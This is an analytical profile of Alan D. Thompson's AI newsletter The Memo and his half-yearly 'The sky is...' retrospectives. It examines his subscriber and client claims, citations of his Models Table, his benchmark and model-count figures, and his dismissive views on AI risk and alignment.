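# Alan D. Thompson's newsletter The Memo and his "The sky is..." AI retrospectives

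## The newsletter and what an edition contains

Alan D. Thompson is an Australian commentator and consultant on artificial intelligence who publishes under the name LifeArchitect.ai. His main regular publication is The Memo, a newsletter he sells through Substack. He also writes half-yearly retrospectives, each titled "The sky is...". Both follow the progress of large language models, which are AI systems such as GPT, Claude and Gemini that learn from large amounts of text to produce and work with language.

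### Thompson's earlier work

Thompson came to AI from work with gifted children. His biography, *AI Consultant*, lists a 2004 degree from Edith Cowan University in computer science, AI and psychology, later study of gifted education, and a 2021 doctorate from an institution he names only as Emerson. He coordinated gifted families work for the Australian branch of Mensa, the society for people with high IQ scores, and chaired Mensa International's gifted families committee for two terms. He left after the Australian branch's journal published his article "The new irrelevance of intelligence" in 2020. In the biography he describes his next work as a return to AI, because he had written a chatbot in 1991, but in The Memo of 30 December 2022 he dated his entry into the field to 2020.

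His first large audience came from Leta AI, a video series he began in April 2021 that by his count has drawn more than five million views. Thompson made the videos in stages, though they look like live conversations, as he explains on his page *The GPT-3 Leta video series*. He typed questions to GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, and sent its written answers to a service that turned them into speech from a synthetic human face. Then he filmed himself asking the questions again while the recorded answers played. He admits to re-asking perhaps one question in ten, and to "a bit of 'cherry picking'". Before each question, the model also received a hidden text describing Leta as clever, cheeky and having "the sum of all knowledge", which Thompson published in full in the *Leta AI Series Archive* (2021). When asked whether Leta was conscious, he said he was not sure, and that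 people should treat GPT-3 as only a very good text predictor.

The Models Table, a database of large language models, dates from the same year. Thompson wrote in The Memo of 17 July 2023 that he had started it for his own benefit and that it had grown to around 146 entries. The newsletter links to it constantly. When a new model appears, Thompson often gives its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks used to compare models. One he favours is GPQA, which he described in the 1 May 2024 edition as 448 multiple-choice questions by PhDs in biology, physics and chemistry.

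### Start, frequency and price

The Memo seems to have begun in the first months of 2022. Thompson calls the edition dated 12 April 2022 "the third email to contributors". It is a short, plain letter that opens "Hi friend" and has no sections. In it he gives readers 72 hours, until 4 April, to send in questions for Leta, so he must have written it around the start of April and put it on Substack afterwards. Subscriptions through Substack started on 17 July 2022. In an endorsement from June 2025, which Thompson reprinted in his edition of 24 May 2026, a reader says the newsletter started "5 years ago", but that would be 2020, which does not fit the other dates.

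On The Memo's description page, Thompson promises an edition "usually once per month", but the newsletter directory Reletter lists it as weekly. Reletter counted 169 issues by late May 2026, or about one every nine days since that third email. The count includes short special editions on single events and at least one standing page of downloads. Ordinary editions came two to three weeks apart between late April and mid-July 2026.

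Thompson does not state a price on the description page, though he sets out a 30-day refund policy, gift and group subscriptions, and a template letter to a reader's manager. In the edition of 5 December 2022 he announced that new subscribers would pay more from January 2023 while existing ones kept their old rate, but he gave no figures. Students, academics and people in developing countries can get a year's subscription by donating whatever they can manage, as he explains on the page *The Memo: Developing Countries*. He insists that everyone on the full list has paid something. Members of the institutional tier get an extended version of the Models Table and one-page briefs on new models. Thompson says he takes no sponsorship, so subscriptions are the newsletter's visible source of income.

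Free readers get the top of an edition and occasionally the whole of one. Three complete editions from December 2022 and July 2023 are open to anyone. Paying readers get the rest, along with special editions, invitations to online roundtables, discount codes for AI products and early copies of the retrospectives. Most of the paid text is not public, so any outside account of The Memo's contents relies on the previews and a handful of open editions. The lower parts of recent editions are known mainly from their tables of contents.

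### The edition of 14 August 2026

Thompson's edition of 14 August 2026 opens like an office memorandum, with lines for "To", "From", "Sent" and "Subject". The recipients listed are the US government, followed by large companies. The subject line is the slogan "AI that matters, as it happens, in plain English".

Two scores follow, in the same typeface and column as the date. The first is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Thompson defines as a machine that performs at the level of an average human in practically every field, including physical tasks. The second is for artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that exceeds that level. In this edition, the AGI score rose from 97 to 98 per cent and the ASI score was 2 out of 50. Both numbers are Thompson's own estimates, though the header doesn't label them as such.

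A quotation comes next, here from Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who predicts that superintelligence will matter most for the things it invents and that the coming decades will be among "the most amazing in history". Thompson adds no comment. His opening quotations often come from people who build AI or work with it all day. The edition of 16 July 2026 opened with a programmer who said that, after a month of running more than twenty AI agents at once, his job had shrunk to asking for what he wanted.

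An informal section of personal news comes before the table of contents. Thompson recommends a podcast interview he gave to the journalist John Ellis, whom he introduces as a longtime subscriber. He also passes on a *Financial Times* report that ByteDance is training a model with ten trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and says the paper "messed up" some of its other estimates. The table of contents lists six parts.

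| Part | What it holds | Some entries on 14 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The BIG Stuff | The news Thompson ranks highest | A humanoid robot system, Claude and the Riemann hypothesis, departures from OpenAI |
| The Interesting Stuff | Other news | Leadership at Google DeepMind, China, data centres in shipping containers |
| Policy | Governments and regulation | Watermarking of AI output, a voluntary US framework |
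| Toys to Play With | Things to try or watch | A game called Claudecraft, AI for houseplants |
| Things I've Been Thinking About | Short personal pieces | How Thompson prepares for media interviews |
| Next | What is coming | The next roundtable |

The first BIG item concerns Gemini Robotics 2, a set of three models from Google DeepMind that controls a whole humanoid robot. Thompson reports that a robot running the models tied knots and sealed ziplock bags, and that the system can adapt to a new two-armed machine from fewer than 200 examples. He then explains in one sentence that he raised the AGI score in the header to 98 per cent because of this result. The third item, on staff leaving OpenAI, is labelled "Exclusive", but the links under it go to *Fortune* and the *Financial Times*. Thompson contributes the headline, about staff heading "for the lifeboats", and a list of eight people who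 left during 2026. He seems to use "Exclusive" for a compilation or an angle of his own as much as for news nobody else has.

Thompson also decides which items are BIG and which are merely Interesting, and his choices can look odd later. In the edition of 5 December 2022, the BIG item was a new version of GPT-3 called text-davinci-003. He put ChatGPT, then five days old, under The Interesting Stuff and called it "next to useless", though he noted that it had already gained a million users.

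The free preview of the August edition stops at the first headline of The Interesting Stuff, about futures contracts on computing power. Just above it, a promotional paragraph advertises "25+ AI analysis items" for full subscribers; free readers have seen three by that point. The cutoff varies by edition. In the July 2026 edition it came directly after the contents list, before any items. In the 28 June 2026 edition it came partway through The BIG Stuff, in the middle of a long timeline of quotations about companies withholding their models.

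### One item, from source to summary

The second BIG item of 14 August is a useful example of how Thompson works because its source is public and detailed. It is about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros (the points where its value is zero) carry information about how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the zeros relevant to the primes lie on a single vertical line. Mathematicians had not managed to prove this for every zero, but they had proved it for at least a certain share of them and had raised that share to 41.6 per cent.

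Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (10 August 2026) announced that an unreleased version of its model Claude had raised the figure to 67.2 per cent. A staff member with no mathematical training had asked the model to attempt the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Told to try again, it spent a day and a half directing about 60 copies of itself. The copies ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's proofs, while the staff member mostly sent encouragement.

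The proof relies heavily on earlier work. In 1973 the mathematician Hugh Montgomery introduced techniques for studying the zeros, which assumed the hypothesis was true. Several later authors found ways to use them without that assumption, and Claude combined their results with a paper Enrico Bombieri published in 2000. Claude's paper, *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, describes the new step in its abstract. Montgomery's argument needed the hypothesis to guarantee that a certain sum over the zeros was positive. Claude instead used an inequality that still holds if some zeros lie off the line. Anthropic added that it did not expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis.

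Thompson's version is two short paragraphs and a sidenote. He first quotes Anthropic's post on Twitter, which acknowledges that Claude "didn't solve" the hypothesis, and then restates the result in his own words, so the jump from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent appears twice. He keeps the most striking details: the non-mathematician, the 60 subagents, the 31 million tokens (word fragments) of output and the messages telling the model to "believe in yourself". These are accurate, except that the 31 million tokens covered both of Claude's sessions, not just the one with the subagents.

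He leaves out the 650 failures, the decades of human work the proof drew on, and Anthropic's doubt about where the method could lead. He also links to Wikipedia instead of explaining what the zeta function is, which doesn't quite fit "plain English". Someone who read only his summary would probably think a model produced the result almost from nothing.

Anthropic reported that two of its own mathematicians "studied and validated" the paper, and thanked two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, who had "examined" it on short notice. Thompson's summary says the in-house mathematicians validated the work "alongside" the outside experts, which implies that all four validated it. Claude also built on earlier results by Goldston, among others, so he was well placed to judge the paper but not a detached reader. The summary omits that earlier work, so its readers couldn't see the connection.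 None of this casts doubt on the theorem, because Claude and an Anthropic employee also wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, as Thompson mentions.

Thompson adds his own commentary in the sidenote. In August he wrote there that his checklist for superintelligence no longer tracks mathematics, because he considers it "a solved problem". The item above it described a model that attempted a famous problem, failed, and improved a related bound. *Scientific American*'s coverage of the result first stressed that the problem was no closer to being solved, then that mathematicians were impressed. Thompson's claim went well beyond this evidence. It is odd to call a whole field solved, and he offered no test for whether one is.

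### What has stayed fixed since January 2024

Thompson's edition of 31 January 2024 has the same memo header and slogan, with AGI at 64 per cent and no line for ASI. It has no opening quotation or contents list. Thompson greets readers with "Welcome back to The Memo" and offers a synth-pop soundtrack that someone had made with GPT-4 and the music generator Suno. The sections then begin in the usual order, with The BIG Stuff followed by The Interesting Stuff. Each item has a headline with a date in brackets, a short summary or excerpt, a link for further reading and sometimes a remark from Thompson.

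Four of the six parts were in place by December 2022, and Thompson had added Policy by July 2023. The May 2024 contents list already had six entries, but the fifth was "Flashback", a look back at older material. Thompson now uses that slot for his own reflections.

The January edition also contains Thompson's own analysis and opinions. Under the headline "Half of all LLM innovations in January were from China", he lists the month's new models with their countries of origin. Eight of the fifteen are Chinese and four are American, so the headline is correct by his count, which leaves out minor updates from OpenAI and most variants of Meta's Llama. He says he asked GPT-4 to draw the chart, found its arithmetic wrong and made the chart by hand. In a sidenote, he scolds OpenAI at length for dropping the year from the dates in its model names. His sidenotes in 2026 are similar. In June, he noticed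 that a new OpenAI chart resembled one he had made in 2023 and suggested, perhaps as a joke, that the cause might be "morphic resonance", a fringe theory in which similar forms influence one another across time.

The free portion shrank from ten complete items in January 2024 to three in August 2026. The wording of the recipient list at the top stayed the same over that period, including the "10,000+ more recipients" at its end.

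## Who is said to read it, and what can be checked

The recipient list at the top of The Memo includes the US government, ten large companies, unspecified "major govts" and "10,000+ more recipients". In a promotional paragraph just above the August 2026 paywall, Thompson claims "10,000+ full subscribers including RAND, Google, and Meta AI" (RAND is an American policy research institute), calls the newsletter "the #1 AI advisory", and cites "a trusted source" who told him that "top brass at the White House" use it. He had printed nearly the same paragraph in May. In his mid-2026 retrospective, *The sky is massive*, Thompson writes that he advises major governments, family offices, RAND and Microsoft "via The Memo".

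Outsiders can't check the White House claim, because Thompson doesn't name his source or the officials, or explain what they use the newsletter for. It may well be true in some form, since government staff read many newsletters. He also doesn't say which ranking "#1" refers to. Reletter lists The Memo at number 64 in one of Substack's charts but doesn't give the category.

### How many subscribers

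Thompson has used the figure of 10,000 since at least January 2024, but he has changed what it counts.

| Date | Figure | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | "10,000+ more recipients" | Header of The Memo |
| February 2024 | "10,000+ readers", in 142 countries | Thompson's website |
| Late May 2026 | "Hundreds of paid subscribers" | Reletter |
| August 2026 | "10,000+ full subscribers" | Promotional paragraph in The Memo |
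| Undated | Both "hundreds" and "thousands of paid subscribers" | The Memo's description page |

A recipient or a reader could be anyone on the free mailing list, while full subscribers have access behind the paywall. If all full subscribers pay, the August claim is much stronger than the 2024 claims, even though the number is the same. The description page may have two figures just because Thompson updated one line and forgot the other.

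Reletter's wording matches Substack's labels for paid newsletters. Substack doesn't publish exact counts, but it awards a "bestseller" badge in three bands, for hundreds, thousands or tens of thousands of paid subscribers. "Hundreds" therefore means between 100 and 999. Thompson is correct to advertise The Memo as a bestseller in Substack's sense, but a newsletter can qualify with a fairly small paying audience.

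Thompson's *Technical highlights* (2025), a two-page sheet about his work, gives the subscription price as US$70 a month. At that rate, 10,000 subscribers would bring in $8.4 million a year, and 999 about $840,000. Actual income would be lower in either case, because early subscribers kept their old rates and some people pay only a small donation.

Both figures could be true in several ways. A company can buy a group subscription for its staff, so one payment may cover many readers. If Substack counts payments and not seats, fewer than 1,000 payments could cover 10,000 people, but only if each covered more than ten on average. Thompson might bill institutional clients outside Substack, and people who donate for access might appear in Substack's system as complimentary subscribers. He could also be counting everyone who has ever paid, or including free readers, in which case "full" is the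 wrong word.

No good evidence favors one of these explanations over the others. A mailing list of 10,000 people seems quite plausible for a newsletter that has been running for four years. If Thompson means that 10,000 people pay, his word is the only evidence for it, and the one outside figure suggests that far fewer do.

### Readers and clients

Thompson's claims about organisations mix three kinds of relationship. An employee may subscribe with a work address, an organisation may hire him for advice, or researchers may cite something he put online for free. Only an organisation that hires him is a client in the ordinary sense.

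Thompson lists RAND under more than one of these descriptions. He includes it in his highlights sheet as one of several research and consulting firms with readers of The Memo, in the August edition as a full subscriber, and in the mid-2026 retrospective as a research team he advises. RAND's relationship with him may not have changed between these lists, if he counts sending someone a newsletter as advising them.

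The same thing happens with the Fortune 500, the list of the largest American companies by revenue. The highlights sheet lists "readers from the majority of F500s". This has become "AI advisory to the majority of Fortune 500s" in OBM's *Dr Alan D Thompson*, a speaker profile on a Northern Territory government website. Even the claim about readers requires at least 251 companies, so if the paid list is under 1,000, more than a quarter of it would have to come from different Fortune 500 firms. It is hard to see how one independent adviser could serve that many companies of this size.

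Thompson names two companies among his recent engagements, the engineering firm Mott MacDonald and Johnson & Johnson. The other entries are anonymous, including a sovereign wealth fund with more than $1 trillion in reserves and "Major UN, EU, G7 governments". He says that many of his contracts are confidential and that some forbid him to identify the client. That is reasonable, but it means his most impressive clients can't be verified. One entry is a "confidential invitation" to train congressional departments and federal agencies, and he doesn't say whether any training took place.

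He makes a similar claim about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Thompson writes that within hours, "major government and financial institutions" were citing his website when they described the model as an early superintelligence. He doesn't name the institutions in the retrospective, and his footnote links to his own page about Mythos.

### What researchers took from him

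Citations are easier to check because the documents are public. Thompson claims in his promotional paragraph that The Memo "features in recent AI papers by Microsoft and Apple". His highlights sheet identifies the papers and describes both as citing his "analysis of frontier AI models" (the most capable models of the time), but it doesn't connect either paper with the newsletter.

The Microsoft paper, written with the University of Washington, is *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024). It tests whether language models can find and correct medical errors in a set of 3,848 clinical texts, a little over half of which contain a deliberate error. Several developers hadn't disclosed how large their models were, so the team added estimates, such as 300 billion parameters for OpenAI's o1-preview. A footnote lists five web pages as sources, the first of which is Thompson's page on o1, but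 the team doesn't specify which estimate came from which page. The team warns that it "cannot vouch for their accuracy" and gives the estimates only as context, so they had no effect on the test scores.

In *UI-JEPA*, Apple researchers Fu, Anantha and colleagues (2024) built a small model that uses phone-screen activity to infer what the user is trying to do. They compared it with much larger commercial models and estimated, from "publicly available information", that GPT-4 Turbo has 880 billion parameters. If that information was Thompson's, as he maintains, Apple's researchers used his work much as Microsoft's did.

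Two papers from February 2026 make more serious use of his data. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson of MIT (not Alan Thompson) studied how much of the progress in language models comes from better methods and how much from more training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. They estimated each model's compute as six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens in its training data. AI companies often keep those numbers secret for their largest models. The only source the team knew of was LifeArchitect.ai, so they took estimates for 16 of their 809 models from the Models Table.

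The MIT team described these estimates as "subject to substantial uncertainty" and repeated the whole analysis without them. The team still found that more compute was the main reason the best models improved. Using his numbers and then testing whether the conclusions depended on them seems a sensible way to handle such data.

Thompson was less careful with the MIT study's results. In the mid-2026 retrospective, he credits MIT with using his data to measure a roughly 5,000-fold rise in training compute between 2023 and 2026. The study's data end in March 2025, so those dates are wrong. The figure also compares only two models, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which were the top scorers in the study's first and last periods. MIT calculated GPT-4.5's compute from Thompson's estimates rather than measuring it.

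When Mertens and colleagues left out Thompson's data, the top model in the last period became DeepSeek V3, and the growth in compute fell to about 80-fold. That figure isn't necessarily right, because leaving out the secretive companies also removes some of the largest models. But the 5,000-fold figure, which Thompson presents to his readers as MIT's measurement, depends heavily on his own guess about GPT-4.5.

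The other paper, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), is by Zhang, Jin and colleagues at Harvard and Stanford. They tried to predict what score a developer can expect from a given amount of training compute. Their main results come from thousands of open models, whose parameters anyone can download. They name LifeArchitect.ai alongside the research group Epoch AI as a public leaderboard for frontier models, and credit LifeArchitect.ai as one of two data sources for an appendix chart.

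Thompson summarises this study as confirming that more compute predictably improves results on most tasks. That fairly describes the main findings, but in the appendix chart Zhang and colleagues found a clear benefit from compute on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond and no pattern of improvement on two mathematics benchmarks. Like the MIT team, they used Thompson's free data and did not cite The Memo.

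His links to governments also come partly from citations. The G7 document he lists, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic and Financial Policymaking* (Videgaray, Aghion and colleagues, 2024), is a report by a panel of eight experts for the group's finance ministers and central bank governors. The panel noted that individual members might not endorse every point. Thompson says the report cites his paper on the data used to train GPT-5. That would be a respectable citation, but it would reflect the judgement of the panel and its drafters, not of seven governments.

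The claimed US government citation is weaker. According to OBM's profile, his work "featured in the US Government's economic research report on AI in 2023". According to the highlights sheet, this report is a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, and the work it cites is his illustrated overview of ChatGPT. Despite its name, the bureau is a private non-profit organisation. The paper's author, the economist Anton Korinek, later sat on the G7 panel, so both citations may come from the same reader.

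### Signs of reach from other people

OBM, the Northern Territory events programme behind that profile, also listed a session by Thompson on AI and business. OBM's account of his education matches his own biography almost word for word, so he or someone working for him probably supplied the text. The listing is decent evidence that the organisers wanted him as a speaker, but it doesn't independently confirm who his clients are.

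Thompson also lists larger speaking engagements. He gave the opening keynote at Devoxx Belgium, a software conference, in 2022, and spoke to Ernst & Young staff in six countries in 2024. He puts the audiences at 4,000 and 700 delegates. The organisers could confirm that he spoke, so these events are better evidence than anonymous contracts. He also says that The Memo "has been discussed on Joe Rogan's podcast". Elsewhere he reports that the show described him as a "hyper-optimist", which is about him rather than the newsletter.

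A few of Thompson's readers are identified by name. John Ellis, a longtime subscriber who interviewed him in 2026, founded the publication News Items and was previously a political analyst at NBC News and a columnist at *The Boston Globe*. Dawid Naude, the chief executive of Pathfindr, recommended The Memo in June 2025 to anyone who wanted to be "in the top 1% of understanding AI globally". Thompson is the source for both men's support, but either could object if he had misrepresented them, whereas no one is named who could object on behalf of the "major govts" said to read it.

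His AGI score has also reached people who don't know who he is. In a 2025 issue titled *The 6% Gap to AGI*, Dylan Curious told readers that AI was 94 per cent of the way to AGI, Thompson's score at the time. He attributed it to "Dr. Alan, a former OpenAI safety researcher", and in the subtitle called him "an ex-OpenAI insider". Thompson's biography lists no job at OpenAI. The mistake made a commentator's personal estimate look like inside information from OpenAI.

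## The retrospectives and their picture of accelerating progress

Thompson began his series of retrospectives with *The sky is on fire* (2021). He followed it with *The sky is bigger than we imagine* and *The sky is infinite* in 2022, *The sky is entrancing* and *The sky is comforting* in 2023, *The sky is quickening* and *The sky is steadfast* in 2024, and *The sky is delivering* and *The sky is supernatural* in 2025. The tenth, *The sky is massive*, came out in June 2026. He has promised another on the second half of 2026. He was still working on the last two end-of-year reports in mid-December, so this one will probably appear later in the month.

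### What a retrospective contains

The first report is an essay about things people had done with AI that year. The later ones share a structure. Thompson opens with an AI-generated picture of a sky, a quotation and a note about whom he advises. He then counts the new models, ranks the best ones by benchmark score, and covers China and humanoid robots. He gives his AGI and ASI scores near the end and returns to the sky in the last lines. In the end-of-2024 report, he writes that it "remains resolute", however many people scream that it is falling.

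The opening quotation usually comes from someone in the AI industry. For the mid-2026 report, Thompson took it from an article on his own website, written as if by a future historian. According to this historian, observers had documented AI's rise since at least 2021, some had sent "formal warnings to international bodies", and many people thought political leaders negligent. Thompson started his series in 2021, wrote to the United Nations in 2022 and accused leaders of negligence in 2023, so these observers closely resemble him. A footnote links to the article, but readers who skip it could easily think someone else wrote the passage.

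Full subscribers to The Memo received the mid-2026 report about a week before Thompson announced it in the 28 June edition. The full text is now free on his website.

Thompson first used AI-written text in his mid-2023 paper *Endgame*, where Google's PaLM 2 supplied less than 5 per cent. For the end-2025 retrospective, he gave Gemini 3 Pro his earlier reports and editions of The Memo, and it wrote around 60 per cent of the final text. Two Claude models wrote around 80 per cent of the next retrospective. He disclosed the 60 per cent figure in a note at the top of the first retrospective and the 80 per cent figure among the references at the end of the second.

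In both reports, the models helped write about their own success. The end-2025 report credits Gemini 3 Pro with reaching the ceiling of two benchmarks, and the mid-2026 report names Claude Opus 4.6 as the first model to pass both of Thompson's test-score thresholds for superintelligence. This didn't necessarily bias either report, but readers can't tell which sentences are his. For example, a model may have worded the passage near the end of the mid-2026 report that compares opening his laptop to Christmas morning and recalls standing at a mixing console in front of 50,000 people, though the memories are presumably his own.

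### From useful applications to money and computing

In 2021 Thompson argued mainly that AI was already useful. Google had used it to lay out a computer chip in under six hours, a job that took human experts months, and GitHub's coding assistant was writing about 30 per cent of new code in some programming languages. He also included a section that he told readers "bound by logic only" to skip. He and a friend who practises angel channelling had typed a prompt into Megatron-11B, a language model from Meta, announcing that Gabriel and Michael were about to speak. The model continued with comforting messages from angels, as one would expect of a text predictor given such a prompt. The friend found the messages deeply applicable to her life, and Thompson called the results fascinating.

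Thompson's retrospective at the end of 2024 focused on the pace of progress, which he called "steady and reliable", and he wrote that the exponential curve had continued. A year later he focused on discoveries. He printed a table of 32 findings that he attributed to AI models and wrote that the table could reasonably have been the whole report.

The mid-2026 report is mostly about how many people use AI and how much is spent on it. Thompson lists a billion monthly users of the ChatGPT app, almost US$1 trillion in expected data-centre spending for the year, and a rise in Anthropic's annualised revenue from about $9 billion to $30 billion in four months. Many of these figures come from company announcements and filings, which makes them easier to check than his earlier claims about machine genius. But use and spending are only indirect evidence of what AI can do.

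One of his headline comparisons is less well supported. He estimates that humans speak and write 176 trillion tokens a day, and reports that Chinese models produced 140 trillion a day in March 2026. He took this as support for his existing forecast that the world's models together would match human output by June. A week later, in The Memo, Thompson stated as fact that AI output had passed human output. That may well be true, since the March figure covered only China, but the report contains no measurement for June.

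### The pace by his own counts

Thompson separately counts the "major" language models he adds to his Models Table and the much larger number that people upload to Hugging Face, a model-sharing website. He calls the uploads derivatives because many are modified versions of existing models. The monthly figures below come from his totals.

| Period | New major models a month | Models Table at the end | Derivatives a month |
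|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 17 | More than 220 | No comparable figure |
| Early 2024 | 20 | More than 350 | Not given |
| Late 2024 | 20 | Close to 500 | 10,667 |
| Early 2025 | 20 | More than 600 | About 12,400 |
| Late 2025 | 15 | More than 700 | About 10,000 |
| Early 2026 | 25 | About 900 | Not given |

These figures don't look much like an exponential curve. The number of major models stayed flat for a year and a half, fell by a quarter and then rose by two thirds. Derivatives appeared slightly less often in late 2025 than a year earlier. The drop from early 2025 was probably steeper than the table shows, because Thompson counted the time between his Hugging Face snapshots of 23 January and 24 June as six months. It was five, which puts the early 2025 rate at nearly 15,000 derivatives a month.

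The counting rules also changed. In mid-2023 Thompson announced "100,000 new models in six months" under a heading about large language models, but he had counted every kind of model on Hugging Face. His later figures cover only models that generate text. In late 2024 and mid-2025 he wrote that his table of major models was "without a focus on" derivatives or Chinese models. He dropped that phrase from the next two reports, and the 2026 count comes from the paid version of the table. Of the 17 new trillion-parameter models he lists for early 2026, 15 are from Chinese labs, and several are successive versions of the same model. If he had begun to count such models more fully, that change would account for some of the jump from 15 to 25.

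Even a consistent count of models would be a poor measure of ability, because mediocre models count as much as very good ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, is a better guide. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, it reported a record of 174, five points above the previous high and ahead of that trend. Thompson's monthly count fell and then rose again over the same period.

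He does cite one good measure of progress. METR, an independent evaluator, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In the mid-2026 report, Thompson gives METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 as 14.5 hours of software work, up from 6.5 hours for the record-holder two months earlier. That comparison is stronger evidence of rapid progress than all his model counts, which make the case look weaker than it is.

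### "All major benchmarks"

"All major benchmarks were saturated this year", Thompson wrote at the end of 2025. By saturated he means that a model had reached the benchmark ceiling, the highest score that should be possible once faulty questions are allowed for. He names four tests:

| Test | His ceiling | Best score he gives | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | About 91% | 92.3% | September 2024 |
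| MMLU-Pro | About 90% | 90.1% | November 2025 |
| GPQA | About 80% | 93.8% | November 2025 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | About 51.3% | 50% | December 2025 |

By Thompson's own dates, models had saturated MMLU the year before and were only "close" on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from specialists in many fields. That leaves two tests for 2025. He doesn't mention FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems that models were still far from solving. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) puts the best FrontierMath score at 94 per cent by September 2026, so Thompson was wrong about December 2025 but less than a year early on this test.

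His ceiling for GPQA is harder to defend. He put it at 74 per cent in mid-2024, about 90 per cent at the end of that year and about 80 per cent in 2025. A score of 93.8 per cent should have made him doubt the last figure. If a fifth of the questions were faulty, a model that answered all the others correctly would still have to match the official answer on more than two thirds of the faulty ones to score that high. It might do that if it had seen the answers in training, but it is more likely that the ceiling was too low.

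The 74 per cent figure comes from *GPQA* (2023), the paper that introduced the test. Rein and colleagues estimated that this share of an extended set of questions had answers beyond dispute. A model can score higher than that because disputed questions still have official answers. AI companies also usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a smaller set that Rein's team selected partly because experts agreed on the answers.

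Thompson's comparison of AI with people has a similar problem. He lists "Human with PhD" at 34 per cent on GPQA in both 2024 rankings, and in the first he concluded that AI "vastly outperforms even the most intelligent humans" on many cognitive tasks. Rein and colleagues got the 34 per cent from skilled people working outside their own subject. Specialists in the subject scored 65 per cent, close to the 67.2 per cent of the best model in Thompson's mid-2024 ranking, though models have since outscored both groups.

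### Three discoveries and their sources

The table gives each of its 32 discoveries a single line, and the details it leaves out tend to be the ones that limit the result.

The first entry credits GPT with "a full scientific paper that passed peer review". The Tokyo company Sakana AI described the experiment in March 2025. Its system had generated papers with little human help, and the staff picked three to submit, with the organisers' agreement, to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers scored one paper high enough for acceptance, and Sakana then withdrew it, as arranged. Workshops accept a much larger share of papers than the main conference, and Sakana judged that none of the three met the main conference's standard. The successful paper described a training method that had not worked as hoped. It was a first for automated research, but hardly a scientific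 discovery in the sense most readers would expect.

The second entry reads "Solved the Potts model for any number of states". Physicists use the Potts model to study materials such as magnets, whose particles can each be in one of several states and influence their neighbours. Six months earlier, Thompson had correctly described the result as covering a one-dimensional version, in which the particles form a line. The end-2025 table leaves out that condition, which makes the problem sound far larger. The physicist Weiguo Yin of Brookhaven National Laboratory had used OpenAI's o3-mini-high to solve the case of three states, then built on that to solve the model for any number of states.

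A third entry is a coolant for computer equipment that Microsoft researchers found with AI in May 2025. It contains no PFAS, a family of long-lasting pollutants. Thompson called it a prototype in the mid-2025 report but not in the table. He lists the responsible model as "o1/o3?", so he wasn't sure which one it was.

Other entries vary just as much. One model "helped solve" a statistics problem, while another translated a known theorem into a form that a computer can check, which is valuable but doesn't produce a new theorem. Nearly half the entries date from November 2025, and four of those come from one Google DeepMind system. Thompson writes that he seems to be the only person keeping such a record, so the clustering may partly reflect when companies published their results and when he noticed them.

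But he was right about the direction. In May 2026 an OpenAI model produced a result on a geometry problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946, and Claude's work on the Riemann zeta function followed in August. Both were bigger achievements than most of the 32.

### Risk, alignment and government

Thompson is dismissive of people who fear AI. In the first retrospective he called them "Chicken Littles", after the hen who thinks the sky is falling. From June 2022 he gave a monthly "AI Cheese Award" to what he considered the worst reactions, including celebrity complaints and national bans. At the end of 2023, he proposed a pause on AI regulation instead of a pause on AI experiments, and wrote that present AI posed "zero threat to humanity via extinction".

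He thinks people fear AI for the same reason they bully gifted children, which is that they feel threatened by anyone who outperforms them. In his 2015 survey of gifted Australian children, 22 per cent reported being bullied for being smart by other children and 14 per cent by teachers. His explanation may be true of some critics, but it has no bearing on whether they are right. His claim of "zero threat" is also about the AI of 2023, while most researchers who worry about extinction are thinking of much more capable systems. He considers such systems himself when he discusses benefits, promising a world without work or money "very soon" and concluding that "any delay to this certainty only hurts humanity".

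This helps explain his warnings to governments. In the press release *AI is making human intelligence irrelevant* (2021), he sounded a "fire alarm" and called on intergovernmental organisations for guidance on AI's ethics and its "enormous opportunities". The following January, in *Artificial intelligence is advancing the achievement of the UN SDGs*, Thompson and Gambhir (2022) asked the United Nations to encourage faster AI development to support its goals on poverty, health and education. They also mentioned false information, bias and job losses in poorer regions, and recommended watermarking AI-generated content. If this is the "formal warning" in the mid-2026 epigraph, it was mostly about the risk of missing AI's benefits.

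Similarly, Thompson and a group of 23 experts both accused the people in charge of negligence, but wanted opposite things from them. In *Artificial general intelligence is here* (2023), a press release dated 25 October, Thompson accused leaders of putting humanity at risk by failing to prepare for AI and embrace it. On the same day, Miles (2023) reported in *Godfathers of tech warns AI firms must be held responsible for harm* on a proposal by the experts, who called it "utterly reckless" to build ever more powerful systems without knowing how to make them safe.

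In *AI Alignment* (2023), Thompson describes alignment, the task of steering AI towards human goals and interests, as a "super wicked problem", meaning one that is urgent, connected to other problems, and in the hands of the people who are causing it. He scorns the standard method, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it towards the answers those people prefer. He quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who compares this to painting a rusty car. Thompson concludes that "no human is smart enough to guide superintelligence", and in mid-2023 he wrote that problems like alignment are "best given to AI itself". In July 2025 he told readers not to waste time on faults that superintelligence would fix "almost immediately anyway".

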